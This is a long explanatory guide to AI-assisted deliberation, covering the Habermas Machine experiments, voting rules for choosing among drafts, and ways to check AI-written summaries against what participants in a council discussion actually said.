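The elections use the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting. It compares the candidates two at a time, and a candidate that beats every other one wins. Sometimes the results form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The method then compares chains of victories, each only as strong as its weakest victory. A finishes ahead of B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A. The team chose this method because it keeps near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, and a model asked for 16 statements will often write nearly the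 same one several times.

When the researchers removed parts of the system, the simulated election had the largest effect on how strongly people endorsed the statements. An organiser who asks a good model for one draft and uses it therefore skips the most valuable step. The small reward model also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large general-purpose model with no special training for the task, but current models are far more capable.

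### What the 2024 experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, the team recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received some training and were promised a generous bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. On each question, the group saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time.

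The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the team controlled for length. Another 155 people who had not taken part judged them clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly each kind of statement summed up the opinions or whether it included the minority's view.

This result is narrower than "AI beats human mediators" suggests. The mediators were not professionals, and they had no critique phase, so they could not correct a draft after hearing the group's objections, as a facilitator would. The speed may matter more in a live discussion, where forty residents won't wait quietly for a rewrite. The machine produced its statements within seconds, while the mediators took several minutes.

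The critiques improved the drafts. Across three sets of groups, totalling 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it simply because they had worked on it, so the team ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, then ranked statements generated with and without them. The groups favoured the statements that used their critiques. This is probably the paper's most useful result for an update round, because it shows that people's objections improve a draft more than a second attempt without them would.

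Opinions within the groups also moved closer together. The team measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 and an even split scores 0. The score rose by about eight points on average. In the first set of groups, the share of groups entirely on one side of the question rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing a group statement, and their agreement did not change. So a statement meant to record a group's opinion can also change it. The effect may not be specific to AI, since the team saw similar movement in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

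To see whose views the statements reflected, the researchers turned every opinion and statement into an embedding and placed it on a line between "agree" and "disagree". They then estimated the mix of majority and minority opinions that would put each statement at its position. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques. This is probably because the first draft leaned towards the majority, the minority objected, and the second draft moved towards the minority's views.

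The weight shows where a statement lies between two sides, but not whether any particular person's reason is still in the text, which needs a separate check. Although the minority gained influence over the wording, opinion moved more often toward the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, found 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023, and used the machine to discuss nine questions in small groups. Endorsement was about as high as in the earlier experiments, and agreement rose again.

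Because every group discussed the same questions, the team could check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. It found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. The evidence was weaker for shifts towards encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers looked for signs that slanted statements had swayed people and found none. But the assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding, which take up much of the time in a real assembly.

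### From typed opinions to live speech

All of these results come from opinions that participants typed without hearing or replying to one another. The reward model therefore had a short paragraph from every participant, answering the same question. A transcript is much less even. The shopkeeper supplies 2,000 words and the parent 300, and a resident who only nodded supplies nothing from which to predict a ranking. The council could address this by asking everyone to type or dictate a few sentences after the discussion, though this would take some time. The 2024 experiments did not test collecting opinions after a discussion.

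In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues place both the gathering of opinions and the management of live discussion outside the system's job. They also list weaknesses in the parts that it does cover:

- The researchers tested groups of no more than five, a size at which human mediators can still compete.
- The reward model may be less accurate for some people, such as those who write non-standard English. They compare such a fault to a confusing ballot paper that some voters struggle to fill in.
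- The drafting model has no mechanism for producing a varied set of candidates, beyond a rule against exact duplicates. If no candidate mentions late buses, the election can't choose one that does.
- The machine assumes that people are sincere. Someone who learns how it behaves might exaggerate an opinion to pull the statement their way.

For larger numbers, they propose grouping people in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level, which is harder when a model processes a thousand opinions at once. The idea remains untested, and it could lose a minority view that is spread across tables. Suppose one person at each of the council's five tables depends on the late bus. Each could be outnumbered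 seven to one, and the table's statement could omit their concern, although together they are an eighth of the room.

### Which draft should win

The rule for choosing between drafts can affect the result. Suppose five residents rate two drafts from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Draft A bans private cars except for deliveries, and Draft B also exempts disabled passengers. Three residents slightly prefer Draft A, and the other two regularly drive someone who can't walk far.

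| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from each of three residents | 6 | 5 |
| Rating from each of the other two | 1 | 5 |
| Residents who prefer it | 3 | 2 |
| Mean rating | 4 | 5 |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 5 |

Draft A wins a head-to-head vote by three to two, so the Schulze method picks it. The method doesn't account for how much the two residents hate A or how little the other three would lose with B. Draft B has the higher mean and minimum, and everybody is fairly happy with it. If the aim is common ground, B looks like the better choice.

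Averages are easy to manipulate, though. If the three residents who prefer A pretend to hate B and rate it 1, B's mean falls to 2.6 and A wins. Averaging also assumes that one person's 5 means the same as another's, which Tessler and colleagues consider questionable. Rankings avoid both problems because they record only the order. Judging each draft by its lowest rating protects whoever is worst off, but it lets one stubborn or dishonest person block any draft. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine tried rules ranging from weighing everyone equally to considering only the most dissenting participant.

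*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) presents a method that accounts for the least satisfied participant while drafting the statement. It searches for wording that fits that participant as well as possible, using a language model to estimate how well the text matches each person's opinion.

A compromise is to protect groups instead of individuals. Max-min agreement takes the percentage of each group that agrees with a statement, and scores the statement by the lowest of those percentages:

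score = min(agreement in group 1, agreement in group 2, ...)

If the three residents form one group and the other two form another, and a rating of 5 or more counts as agreeing, draft A scores 0 and draft B scores 100 per cent. This method has the same aim as group-informed consensus in Polis. It depends on having the right groups, and it does not protect a minority that cuts across them.

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose the proportional veto core, a rule that needs no predefined groups. They object that the Schulze method readily overrides a minority to satisfy a slight majority, and that the Habermas Machine's good record with minorities holds only on average. Under their rule, any set of voters can block a draft if they all prefer the same drafts to it and those drafts make up a large enough share of the total. Smaller sets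 need a larger share. A set with 40 per cent of the voters needs more than 60 per cent of all the drafts.

With only two drafts, as in the council example, the rule favours the majority even though it is meant to protect minorities. The two residents are 40 per cent of the voters, so to block A they would have to prefer more than 60 per cent of the drafts to it. They prefer only B, which is half of the drafts. The other three voters need to prefer more than 40 per cent of the drafts to B, and A is half, so they can block B.

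If a draft C is added that all five residents rate 4, the two residents can block A, because they prefer both B and C to it, and those are two-thirds of the drafts. The other three can no longer block B, because the only draft they prefer to it is A, which is now a third of the drafts. Everyone prefers B to C, which rules out C and leaves B as the winner. The Schulze method still picks A.

So the veto is of little use unless there are enough drafts, and whoever decides the mix of drafts can influence which one wins. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters would have to find the source of the drafts acceptable, but they also think the mix carries useful information. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements, which voters regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. The Schulze method treats the 99 much like a single candidate, so a slight majority could make the insulting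 one win. Under the veto rule, even a small minority could block it.

They tested several rules on simulated voters, with a language model playing 100 different people and ranking 100 statements on each topic. They gave each rule only 20 of those voters and 20 of those statements. They scored the winning statement by the smallest share of voters that one would have to remove from every objecting coalition so that none could block it, so lower scores are better. On abortion, one of their three most divisive topics, the average score was 0.1 per cent for a veto-based rule, 1.1 per cent for the Schulze method and 8.7 per cent for plurality voting, in which everyone names one favourite. A statement picked at random scored 6.1 per cent.

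For these simulated voters, the Schulze method had a real but small weakness, while plurality did worse than chance. The Borda count, which gives each draft points for its position in every ranking, came second to the veto rule on all six topics and is much easier to explain to a room of people. The council could reasonably use Borda to cut a long list of drafts to three or four, then check how each one does in whichever opinion group favours it less before anyone votes.

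### Drafting for hundreds or thousands of people

Other teams have drafted statements for far more than five people at a time. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, describe a method they tested in OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme. In a collective dialogue, participants on the online platform Remesh read about an issue, type answers to open questions, and vote on a sample of other people's answers. Software predicts the votes they didn't cast. The team used three dialogues for each policy:

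1. A first sample of 250 to 300 Americans gave their views, and the software picked out the answers with the highest max-min agreement across demographic groups. GPT-4 turned these into policy clauses, and the software matched each clause with the answer closest to it and estimated how well that answer justified it. The facilitators chose which clauses to keep, and experts suggested revisions.

2. A second sample of 250 to 300 commented on the draft policy, and the facilitators revised it again.

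3. About 1,000 more people voted on the final clauses and on the policy as a whole.

The team ran this three times, on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. Each run took about two weeks and cost around $10,000. Overall support was 75 per cent for the medical policy (70 per cent in the least supportive demographic group), 78 per cent for vaccines (72) and 81 per cent for wars (75). Support for individual clauses ranged from 63 to 95 per cent.

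The clauses were fairly specific. Under one, an AI assistant should trust medical journals over a drug company when the two contradict each other. This suggests that specific policies can win broad support, although human experts had helped with the wording. The final voters were a fresh sample of the public, so their votes don't show whether the people who wrote the original answers recognised their own views in the result. No one voted on a policy written without GPT-4 for comparison.

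The team later used a version of this method with the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, around 120 of whom took part in the joint phase in 2024. GPT-4 listed the distinct ideas in the answers that had support on all sides, then wrote a statement for each. Native speakers reviewed the wording, and the statements went to a vote only after representatives of each side considered them fair. The final vote involved no AI, so that nobody had to trust a model to believe the result. All ten published statements had at least 84 per cent agreement in each of three groups: Jewish Israelis, Palestinians with Israeli citizenship, and Palestinians from Gaza or the West Bank. The participants already worked for peace, so the figures don't represent Israeli or Palestinian public opinion. According to Konya and colleagues, the model did in a few hours what can take months of negotiation over wording.

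We the People is larger again. Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, ran it with the Napolitan Institute, an American public opinion organisation. The Napolitan Institute (2025) reports that the first conversation, on freedom and equality, brought together over 2,400 people, five from every congressional district. They spent a combined 2,700 hours and produced 1.6 million words. This averages over an hour and about 670 words each, roughly ten times the length of a typical opinion in the Habermas Machine experiments. According to Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*, people gave their views in their own words, responded to each other, and then voted on propositions that AI had generated from all the conversations.

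Jigsaw reports that over 2,500 people took part in the series. More than 90 per cent felt that the summary represented their opinions, and nearly 80 per cent felt they better understood other people's. Civic Tech Field Guide's *What Do Freedom & Equality Mean to Americans Today?* adds that the share who felt heard by other Americans rose from 40 to 68 per cent. These are good signs about the experience of taking part, but they concern the conversation and its summary and provide little evidence about the propositions.

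Power 107's *AI polling* gives two examples of the AI-written statements on equality, one of which is that the law should treat everyone alike. Almost any American could agree with that, including people on opposite sides of current disputes about the law. It may fairly state a shared ideal, which was what the project wanted, but a city council could not act on an equally general statement about cars.

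### Does optimising for agreement reward vague wording?

The Recursive Public pilot suggested that broad wording wins agreement more easily than a specific plan. If so, any system that keeps the statements with the most support will tend to favour vague ones. Konya and colleagues warn that methods based only on agreement may have a natural bias towards "anodyne" statements that are no use as the basis for a peace agreement, for example. Tessler and colleagues similarly note that simply expanding the Habermas Machine to large groups and optimising for endorsement might produce short, bland statements with little substance.

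In simulations by Chooi and colleagues, a GPT model wrote common-ground statements from only the name of the topic, with no information about the voters. On abortion, these drafts were about as hard for a minority to block as the winners of the Schulze method, and they beat a randomly chosen statement on five of the six topics. When the model also read 20 of the voters' statements, its drafts became easier to block on five of the six. The researchers note that the drafts were generally hard to block, and take this as a sign that what the model writes as common ground matches their own definition. But a statement based on nothing the voters said can evidently score well on this measure, so a good score is poor evidence that the model used their statements.

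These drafts generally did less well when all the simulated voters were conservative. They still beat a random statement on four of the six topics, but did worse than a random statement on abortion and the environment. Even bland wording reflects a political viewpoint, so it may not be popular with a group whose politics differ from the model's defaults.

The best evidence against this comes from the 2024 experiments, where outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements more informative than those of human mediators, even though the machine was built to maximise endorsement. But those statements were paragraphs of about 126 words for groups of five, which left room for everyone's conditions. A drafter who has to fit a Polis statement into one sentence must again choose between naming the exemptions and saying that the city should "balance the needs of all road users".

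One remedy is to score a statement's specificity separately from its support. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, has a language model grade statements from 0 to 100 on qualities such as how clear, concrete and testable they are. Its guidance gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may have high support but low quality. The council could discard any draft below a minimum grade and choose among the rest by support. The council would still need to check the details, because a model can make a statement more specific by inventing them, as it did when it added "from 10 am to 6 pm" to the car ban.

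Asking people to rank statements also helps to find what they care about most. The peacebuilders both rated and ranked the final statements, in two lists of five. In each list, the statement with the highest minimum agreement across the three groups ranked fourth. Among the messages to residents of the region, for example, the statement recognising both peoples' right to self-determination had at least 96 per cent agreement in every group but ranked fourth. The statement demanding an end to occupation and settlement expansion had the lowest minimum agreement, 84 per cent, but ranked second.

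Some critics object to the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. On this reading, Habermas treats consensus as a precondition for a certain kind of discussion, and doesn't think deliberation should be organised to produce it. The machine's developers reply that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view. People may endorse one because it describes their remaining disagreement fairly.

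That reply is convincing for a written summary, but less so for a statement in a vote, where agreement is counted. If the model drafts only compromises, the cyclist can't vote for a ban without exemptions, and the council won't learn how many residents would have joined him. The simplest protection is to require at least one draft that takes a clear side on whatever people argued about most, and to exempt that draft from any test of broad support used to decide what goes to the vote.

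## Checking the draft against what people said

Before the council puts a draft to the vote, someone has to compare the draft and the summary behind it with the discussion, because strong support for a draft doesn't show that it reflects what people said.

### How a summary goes wrong

Suppose six residents discuss the car ban. The shopkeeper says, "I'd accept a ban, but only if lorries can still reach my door." The cyclist answers, "No exemptions at all. Every one becomes a loophole." The nurse and the student both say they finish after the last bus. The retired bus driver says, "Then put the late buses back before you ban anything." The parent wants the cars gone because of the fumes outside her daughter's school.

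A model then writes this summary: "Most of the discussion concerned deliveries. The parent would accept a ban if lorries could still get through, while the cyclist had some reservations about exemptions. One person mentioned late buses. Residents also suggested a park-and-ride site."

It reads smoothly, but it has something wrong in every sentence.

| Error | In the summary | In the discussion |
|---|---|---|
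| Invention | Residents suggested a park-and-ride site | Nobody mentioned one |
| Omission | Nothing about fumes | The parent's reason for wanting a ban |
| Softening | The cyclist "had some reservations" | He rejected every exemption |
| Wrong weight | Mostly deliveries, one mention of buses | One person raised deliveries, three raised buses |
| Wrong speaker | The parent would accept a ban with lorries exempt | The shopkeeper said so |

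A model drafting from this summary would probably write a statement proposing a ban that exempts deliveries, and the facilitator might count the parent as a supporter. The model might not write a statement about the late buses, which half the group raised.

A summary can also make a position firmer than it was, as "The shopkeeper supports a ban" does by dropping her condition. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten types of error that a model should look for in summaries of financial texts, including lost qualifiers, reversed negations and merged claims. All ten concern text that is in the summary, so a tool that looks only for these errors would not catch the omission of the parent's point about fumes, and could pass a summary that ignores half the participants.

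*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) has an eleven-question checklist for summaries of conversations. The questions include whether each opinion is credited to the person who voiced it and whether the summary reverses anyone's stance. Its developers relaxed other questions to allow plausible interpretation, because human annotators had accepted it. A summary may report only one of a speaker's mixed views. That may be fine for office meeting minutes, but in a deliberation, a compromise could often start from those mixed views. The shopkeeper, for example, accepts a ban but insists on her lorries, and a summary that reported only one of these views would mislead.

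### DeliberationBank

How often models make such errors in real deliberations is hard to say, because most tests use something easier to collect. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) presents DeliberationBank, a large set of typed opinions and human judgements of the summaries that models wrote from them. The researchers built it in three stages:

1. They chose ten questions. Five had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open-ended, such as how to change the tipping system. For each question, 300 people in the United States typed an opinion, which made 3,000 in all.

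2. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarised samples of these opinions and produced 750 summaries.

3. Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, typed their own opinion on the question and then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Representativeness meant how far it reflected the rater's own perspective, and informativeness how much useful information it gave. Neutrality meant balance, and policy approval meant whether the rater would want policymakers to use it. Each person also compared the summary with a second one.

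The raters had not written any of the opinions behind the summaries. Their ratings show whether members of the public find their own views in the text, but not whether the model misquoted someone. The shopkeeper would notice a misquotation at once in a summary of her own table.

The researchers also gave the rating task to language models, because hiring 4,500 people to check every new summary is impractical. They measured the correlation between the models' ratings and the human ones, where 1 means both sets of ratings follow the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. No general-purpose model scored above 0.4 on any of the four qualities, and the smallest models did worst.

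So the team trained its own judge, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human judgements. This small model takes the question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts the four scores that person would give. On the other 900 judgements, its scores had an overall correlation of about 0.48 with people's scores, compared with about 0.20 for the next best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At 0.03 seconds per judgement, it could check a summary against the opinions of all forty residents in just over a second. Most general models took more than eight seconds for a single judgement.

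The judge doesn't transfer well to new questions. When the team tried it on two, about phones in schools and flexible work, the correlation for representativeness fell from 0.47 to 0.20, and for informativeness from 0.44 to 0.05. Training the much larger GPT-4.1 on the same judgements didn't solve the problem. A council with a new local question would need new human ratings before it could rely on such a judge, and it won't have them during a meeting.

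The researchers then used DeliberationJudge to compare 18 language models. GPT-5 Mini scored highest, at 0.622, and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B lowest, at 0.550. The scale maps human ratings of 1 to 5 onto 0.25 to 0.75, so these scores correspond to ratings of roughly 4.0 and 3.4. The top four models, all from the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, were within 0.01 of each other, which is far too close to choose between them with a judge this imprecise. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, then levelled off.

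### Minority opinions in DeliberationBank

The more useful finding for an organiser is that, with all 18 models, people who said their view differed from that of most Americans scored lower on representativeness. The researchers tested this by collecting 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI has changed people's lives. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs, or about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale, and was about 0.02 on AI.

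The team also used software to pick out opinions that were unusual in meaning. On the ten original questions, these scored 0.036 lower than the rest on average, or about 0.3 of a rating point. Groups picked at random differed by only 0.001. The average gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for all 18 models, so switching models would not have helped much.

Asking who felt left out and using software to look for unusual points identified largely different people, with an overlap of under 10 per cent. Many who felt they were in a minority had written something quite common, for instance that they weren't sure about tariffs and wanted more data. Another person wrote about using AI to help ferment kombucha, which was rare, but didn't feel in a minority. A facilitator who uses only one method will therefore miss many of the people the other would find.

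Part of this gap may come from DeliberationJudge, which produced the scores and may underrate unusual opinions whatever the summary contains. The comparison with random groups can't rule this out. Neither method accounts for opinion groups, either. The sixteen residents in the council's smaller group may hold ordinary views and still be outnumbered in the summary.

### Who gets left out, and which way summaries lean

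Debates with named speakers are closer to the council's case. For *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches in total. Speakers in the middle of a debate generally fared worst. Summaries by two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, left out many of them entirely, and those by the Claude models favoured people who spoke early. Speaking order affected GPT-5's summaries least.

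The DeliberationBank team found no such effect of order when it tested two models on lists of typed comments. This may be because many people in a list make the same point, so the summary includes it wherever it appears, while a speech in a debate appears only once. A live discussion has some points that many people repeat and some that are made only once.

Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers made no significant difference to this bias. Splitting the work into steps helped. A model first summarised each speech under fixed headings (issue, position, argument and proposal), then combined the speeches heading by heading, and finally wrote the summary. The council could do the same with each resident's remarks. But splitting the work didn't remove the other gaps Cunningham and colleagues found. Speakers of languages with less text online fared worse, even when the model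 worked from official English translations. Left-of-centre parties got fuller coverage, most clearly from the Claude models, mainly because the summaries left out more of what the other parties had said.

Findings on political slant in news summaries are less consistent. In *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026), Kennedy, Parker and colleagues found that nine models drifted towards centrist framing, which is close to what happened to the cyclist. By contrast, the models in *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) produced only 4 to 22 per cent centrist content when given equal numbers of left, centre and right-leaning articles. Most overrepresented the right, while the smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked four models for neutral summaries of 1,018 political reports and found that Gemini leaned right compared with the others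 and GPT slightly left.

Softening also occurs outside politics. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the older, small models tested changed the framing in about 15 per cent of their summaries of interviews and product reviews. In the review summaries, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports the most reassuring result, which its title states, but it also found that summaries on some topics leaned left. On abortion, 10 per cent of neutral articles got a left-leaning summary and 4 per cent a right-leaning one. On immigration, the figures were 10 and 2 per cent. Summaries of neutral articles from right-leaning outlets leaned right more often than left, at 9 per cent compared with 1 per cent.

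So there is no standard slant for an organiser to correct. It would be more useful to run the chosen model on a short practice transcript beforehand, run it again with the speakers' positions swapped, and check whether each side gets the same treatment both times.

### Scoring the draft against every contribution

Evaluating a whole summary can take longer than writing one. Small and colleagues propose splitting the evaluation into one check per comment. A language model reads the summary and a single comment, then rates the coverage from 1 (the summary ignores the comment) to 5 (it covers all the information in the comment). Software then shows a human editor the comments with the lowest scores. The team also imagines an editing screen that highlights neglected comments as the editor types.

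On the faulty summary, the parent's remark about fumes would score 1 and the retired bus driver's demand perhaps 2, so the facilitator would look at those first. The shopkeeper's remark might well score 4, because her condition is in the summary, although under the parent's name. The check would miss the park-and-ride site, which no participant mentioned, because it only tests whether what people said appears in the summary.

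Cunningham and colleagues check for misattributed views by giving a second model only the summary and asking it what a particular speaker argued. They then compare the answer with that speaker's own words. If the model answers that the parent would exempt lorries, but she never said so, the summary may have attributed someone else's view to her.

They also show why an ordinary similarity score is inadequate. In a toy debate about spending money on doughnuts, BERTScore, a widely used measure, gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped two opposed speakers' opinions and only 0.62 to a legitimate paraphrase. When they scored each speaker separately, the swap got 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56. This ranks the two correctly, but the margin is so narrow that the scores are better for deciding what to check first than for passing or failing a draft.

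A summary can keep a proposal but leave out the reasons people gave for or against it. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) tests a way to find missing reasons by mapping the arguments for and against each proposal in a debate and comparing them with those in the summary. For the council, this could show that the summary includes "put the late buses back" but omits the nurse's shift as a reason for it.

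Residents who never spoke have no contribution to score, but they did vote. Small and colleagues suggest that a good summary should let a reader predict people's votes. If a resident's votes are hard to predict from the summary, it may not represent them well, and the facilitator could ask them whether it does.

All of these checks depend on a model's judgement, and the general models in DeliberationBank were poor judges. They may be better at deciding whether a summary contains a particular comment, since that is easier than predicting whether the comment's author would feel represented, and newer models may do better still. Even so, the facilitator should read a few of the high-scoring comments as well as the low-scoring ones.

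Coverage should be scored differently for summaries and draft statements. A summary should include every contribution, but a one-sentence statement can't, so it is fairer to check that each main position appears in at least one of the drafts. For example, the draft proposing a ban with exemptions can omit the cyclist's view and still be accurate, because another draft covers that view.

### Following the source links

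With source links, the facilitator works from the draft back to the discussion, opening the passage behind each phrase and checking whether it supports the phrase. The park-and-ride site has no source passage. The remark about lorries links to the shopkeeper, not the parent, and "some reservations" links to the words "No exemptions at all."

Even careful researchers miss wrong attributions. The author who analysed the interviews for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), a study of only five software engineers, had checked the quotations against the original transcripts. The team then had Claude check them again before publication, and it found several credited to the wrong participant.

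Following links won't reveal an omission, though, because an omitted point has no phrase to click on. The fumes would stay missing even if the facilitator checked every link. Links also don't show whether the summary gives each view the right weight, since every phrase could have a genuine source while all the sources come from the same two people. And if the transcript is wrong, a summary that repeats the error will still match it.

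To save time, the facilitator can first check numbers, conditions, names and words such as "most" or "agreed", because errors in these do the most harm.

### Asking the speakers

The shopkeeper knows what she meant better than a model or a facilitator does. Beth Simone Noveck, in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, argues that people should be able to contest AI summaries that represent them. Small and colleagues planned to show participants automated summaries for feedback, in short pieces that each cover one group's perspective on one topic, to avoid overwhelming them.

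Qualitative researchers call this member checking. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* presented its preliminary findings to the people interviewed for it. They confirmed some claims, qualified or contradicted others, and added examples that went into the final paper. But only four of the five interviewees could attend. In a public meeting, the people who leave early are likely to have a late shift or a child to collect. If the summary omits a point a nurse made, she may already have gone home and be unable to correct it.

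Speakers are good at judging whether a summary reflects their own remarks but much worse at judging whether it reflects everyone else's, so the shopkeeper may not notice that the fumes are missing. Some people will be too polite to object in front of the room, and others may accept a version that sounds better than what they said. Someone may also reject an accurate summary because they have changed their mind or regret how they put it. In that case, the new view should be recorded without treating the old summary as false.

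Asking participants "Does this report what you said, and if not, which words are wrong?" is a better test of a summary than asking "Did you feel heard?" People can feel heard because the others at the table listened to them, even if the summary is inaccurate. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to divide money between charities, some with an AI that summarised the discussion and some without. The average rating for feeling heard was 4.4 with the summaries and 4.5 without AI, a difference well within the spread between individuals.

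### Dembrane

Dembrane, a Dutch company, builds this kind of review into the meeting. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes how it works. Participants scan a QR code, talk in small groups and record their conversations on their own phones. The software transcribes the recordings, looks for themes across the groups and can produce an analysis while everyone is still there to check, challenge and refine it. Moreau explains in *ECHO by Dembrane*, a guide for users of the participation platform Go Vocal, that the software can analyse several transcripts together and write reports from them.

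The company claims almost 3,000 projects and about 20,000 conversations in two years, with around 6,000 hours of recordings, an average of about 18 minutes per conversation. Its clients include Amsterdam and Vienna, and it has supported a citizens' assembly in Luxembourg. The figures show that people can routinely record and analyse meetings this way, but they don't include how often participants corrected the analysis or whether those corrections made it more accurate.

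A Ukrainian organisation tried the tool at a session of its Deliberative Democracy Lab. In Bridge's *An AI assistant for group discussions* (2026), the testers report that the group and the moderator no longer had to take notes, and that the results became more nuanced the more often they returned to the tool during the discussion. It handled Ukrainian fairly well, apart from grammatical cases and gender. However, the testers' prompts favoured majority opinions, and minority voices got lost. Bridge concluded that protecting minority views requires a separate instruction. The instruction about equal attention achieved little in the European Parliament study, so it would be wise to check afterwards that such an instruction has worked.

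*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Jorim Theuns, one of Dembrane's founders, warns against giving the transcripts to a language model and handing its summary back to the group as "what you said". Practitioners compare the effect to a layer of plastic wrap between people and their own work. Chwalisz and colleagues prefer that a facilitator review a first draft and the group then revise it together. Their main concern is that people will lose practice in reaching a shared judgement. A more immediate problem is that residents who receive a finished text may feel that objecting would hold everyone up. Making it plain that the text is a draft invites corrections.

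### When to reject a draft

Suppose twelve people have spoken, and each rates the summary from 1 to 5 for how well it reports what they said. Nine give it a 5 and three give it a 1. The mean is:

(9 × 5 + 3 × 1) / 12 = 48 / 12 = 4.0

Three of the twelve speakers feel misreported, but the mean rating is 4.0, so an organiser who set a pass mark of 3.5 would go ahead. The mean would be the same if all twelve had given a 4, and then nobody would have a serious complaint. If the three are the nurse, the student and the retired bus driver, the summary has failed on the point they share.

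The organisers should therefore count the low ratings and find out the reason for each. No study has tested a particular threshold, but the council could use a rule like this:

1. Before anyone sees a draft, the facilitator removes every phrase with no passage behind it.

2. Everyone who spoke rates the summary privately. Anyone who gives it a 1 or 2 names the words that are wrong or the point that is missing.

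3. The facilitator checks each complaint against the recording. If a draft reverses someone's position, credits it to the wrong person or drops a condition they insisted on, one confirmed complaint is enough to reject it.

4. If more than one speaker in ten gives the summary a 1 or 2, the facilitator rejects it along with the drafts that came from it, whatever the mean. That takes two people out of twelve, or five out of forty.

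5. The model rewrites the text once, with the complaints in front of it. If a complaint is still unresolved after that, whoever has authority over the final wording either drops the draft or shows the objection beside it.

The third step requires the recording to support a complaint, so one participant can't block a draft merely because they dislike the proposal. It also protects a single person whom the summary has misreported, even if the other eleven are satisfied. If the summary misses a point, the facilitator adds it and, if no draft covers it, asks for another draft. The omission alone doesn't rule out a statement. The one-in-ten limit is a matter of judgement, and a council with time to spare could set it lower.

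The rule takes a good deal of time. Here is a rough estimate for the twelve speakers and their three complaints, with one facilitator and a summary of about 120 words:

| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Check the draft's source links | 3 |
| Read and rate the summary, write complaints | 3 |
| Check three complaints against the recording | 3 to 6 |
| Rewrite, and check the new links | 3 |
| Read and rate again | 2 |
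| Total | 14 to 17 |

That is about as long as an entire round with the Habermas Machine. If nobody complains, the check takes about six minutes. With forty residents, reading and rating take no longer, because everyone does them at once. But if a quarter of them complained, one facilitator would need 10 to 20 minutes to check the ten complaints. With a facilitator at each of the five tables, it would take 2 to 4 minutes. The council could also schedule the break at this point, provided the people with complaints stay long enough to explain them.

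## Putting a revised statement to the vote

Once a draft has passed these checks, the council can put it to the vote. By then all forty residents have voted on the original ban, but the 22 who agreed with it have not said what they think of a ban with exemptions. Carrying the old votes over to the new wording would save time but could misrepresent residents' views. If the cyclist was one of the 22, he would be recorded as supporting the exemptions he had just argued against. The shopkeeper, who voted disagree because of her deliveries, would appear to oppose the version that lets her lorries through.

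### How much wording matters

Exemptions change the proposal, but votes can also change when only the wording does. In 1941 the survey researcher Donald Rugg reported an experiment in which some Americans were asked whether the country should forbid public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should allow them. Among those with an opinion, 54 per cent of the first group would forbid the speeches and 75 per cent of the second would not allow them, although both answers amount to the same policy. If a model reworded "ban private cars" as "stop allowing private cars", the statement might gain or lose votes even though the policy had not changed.

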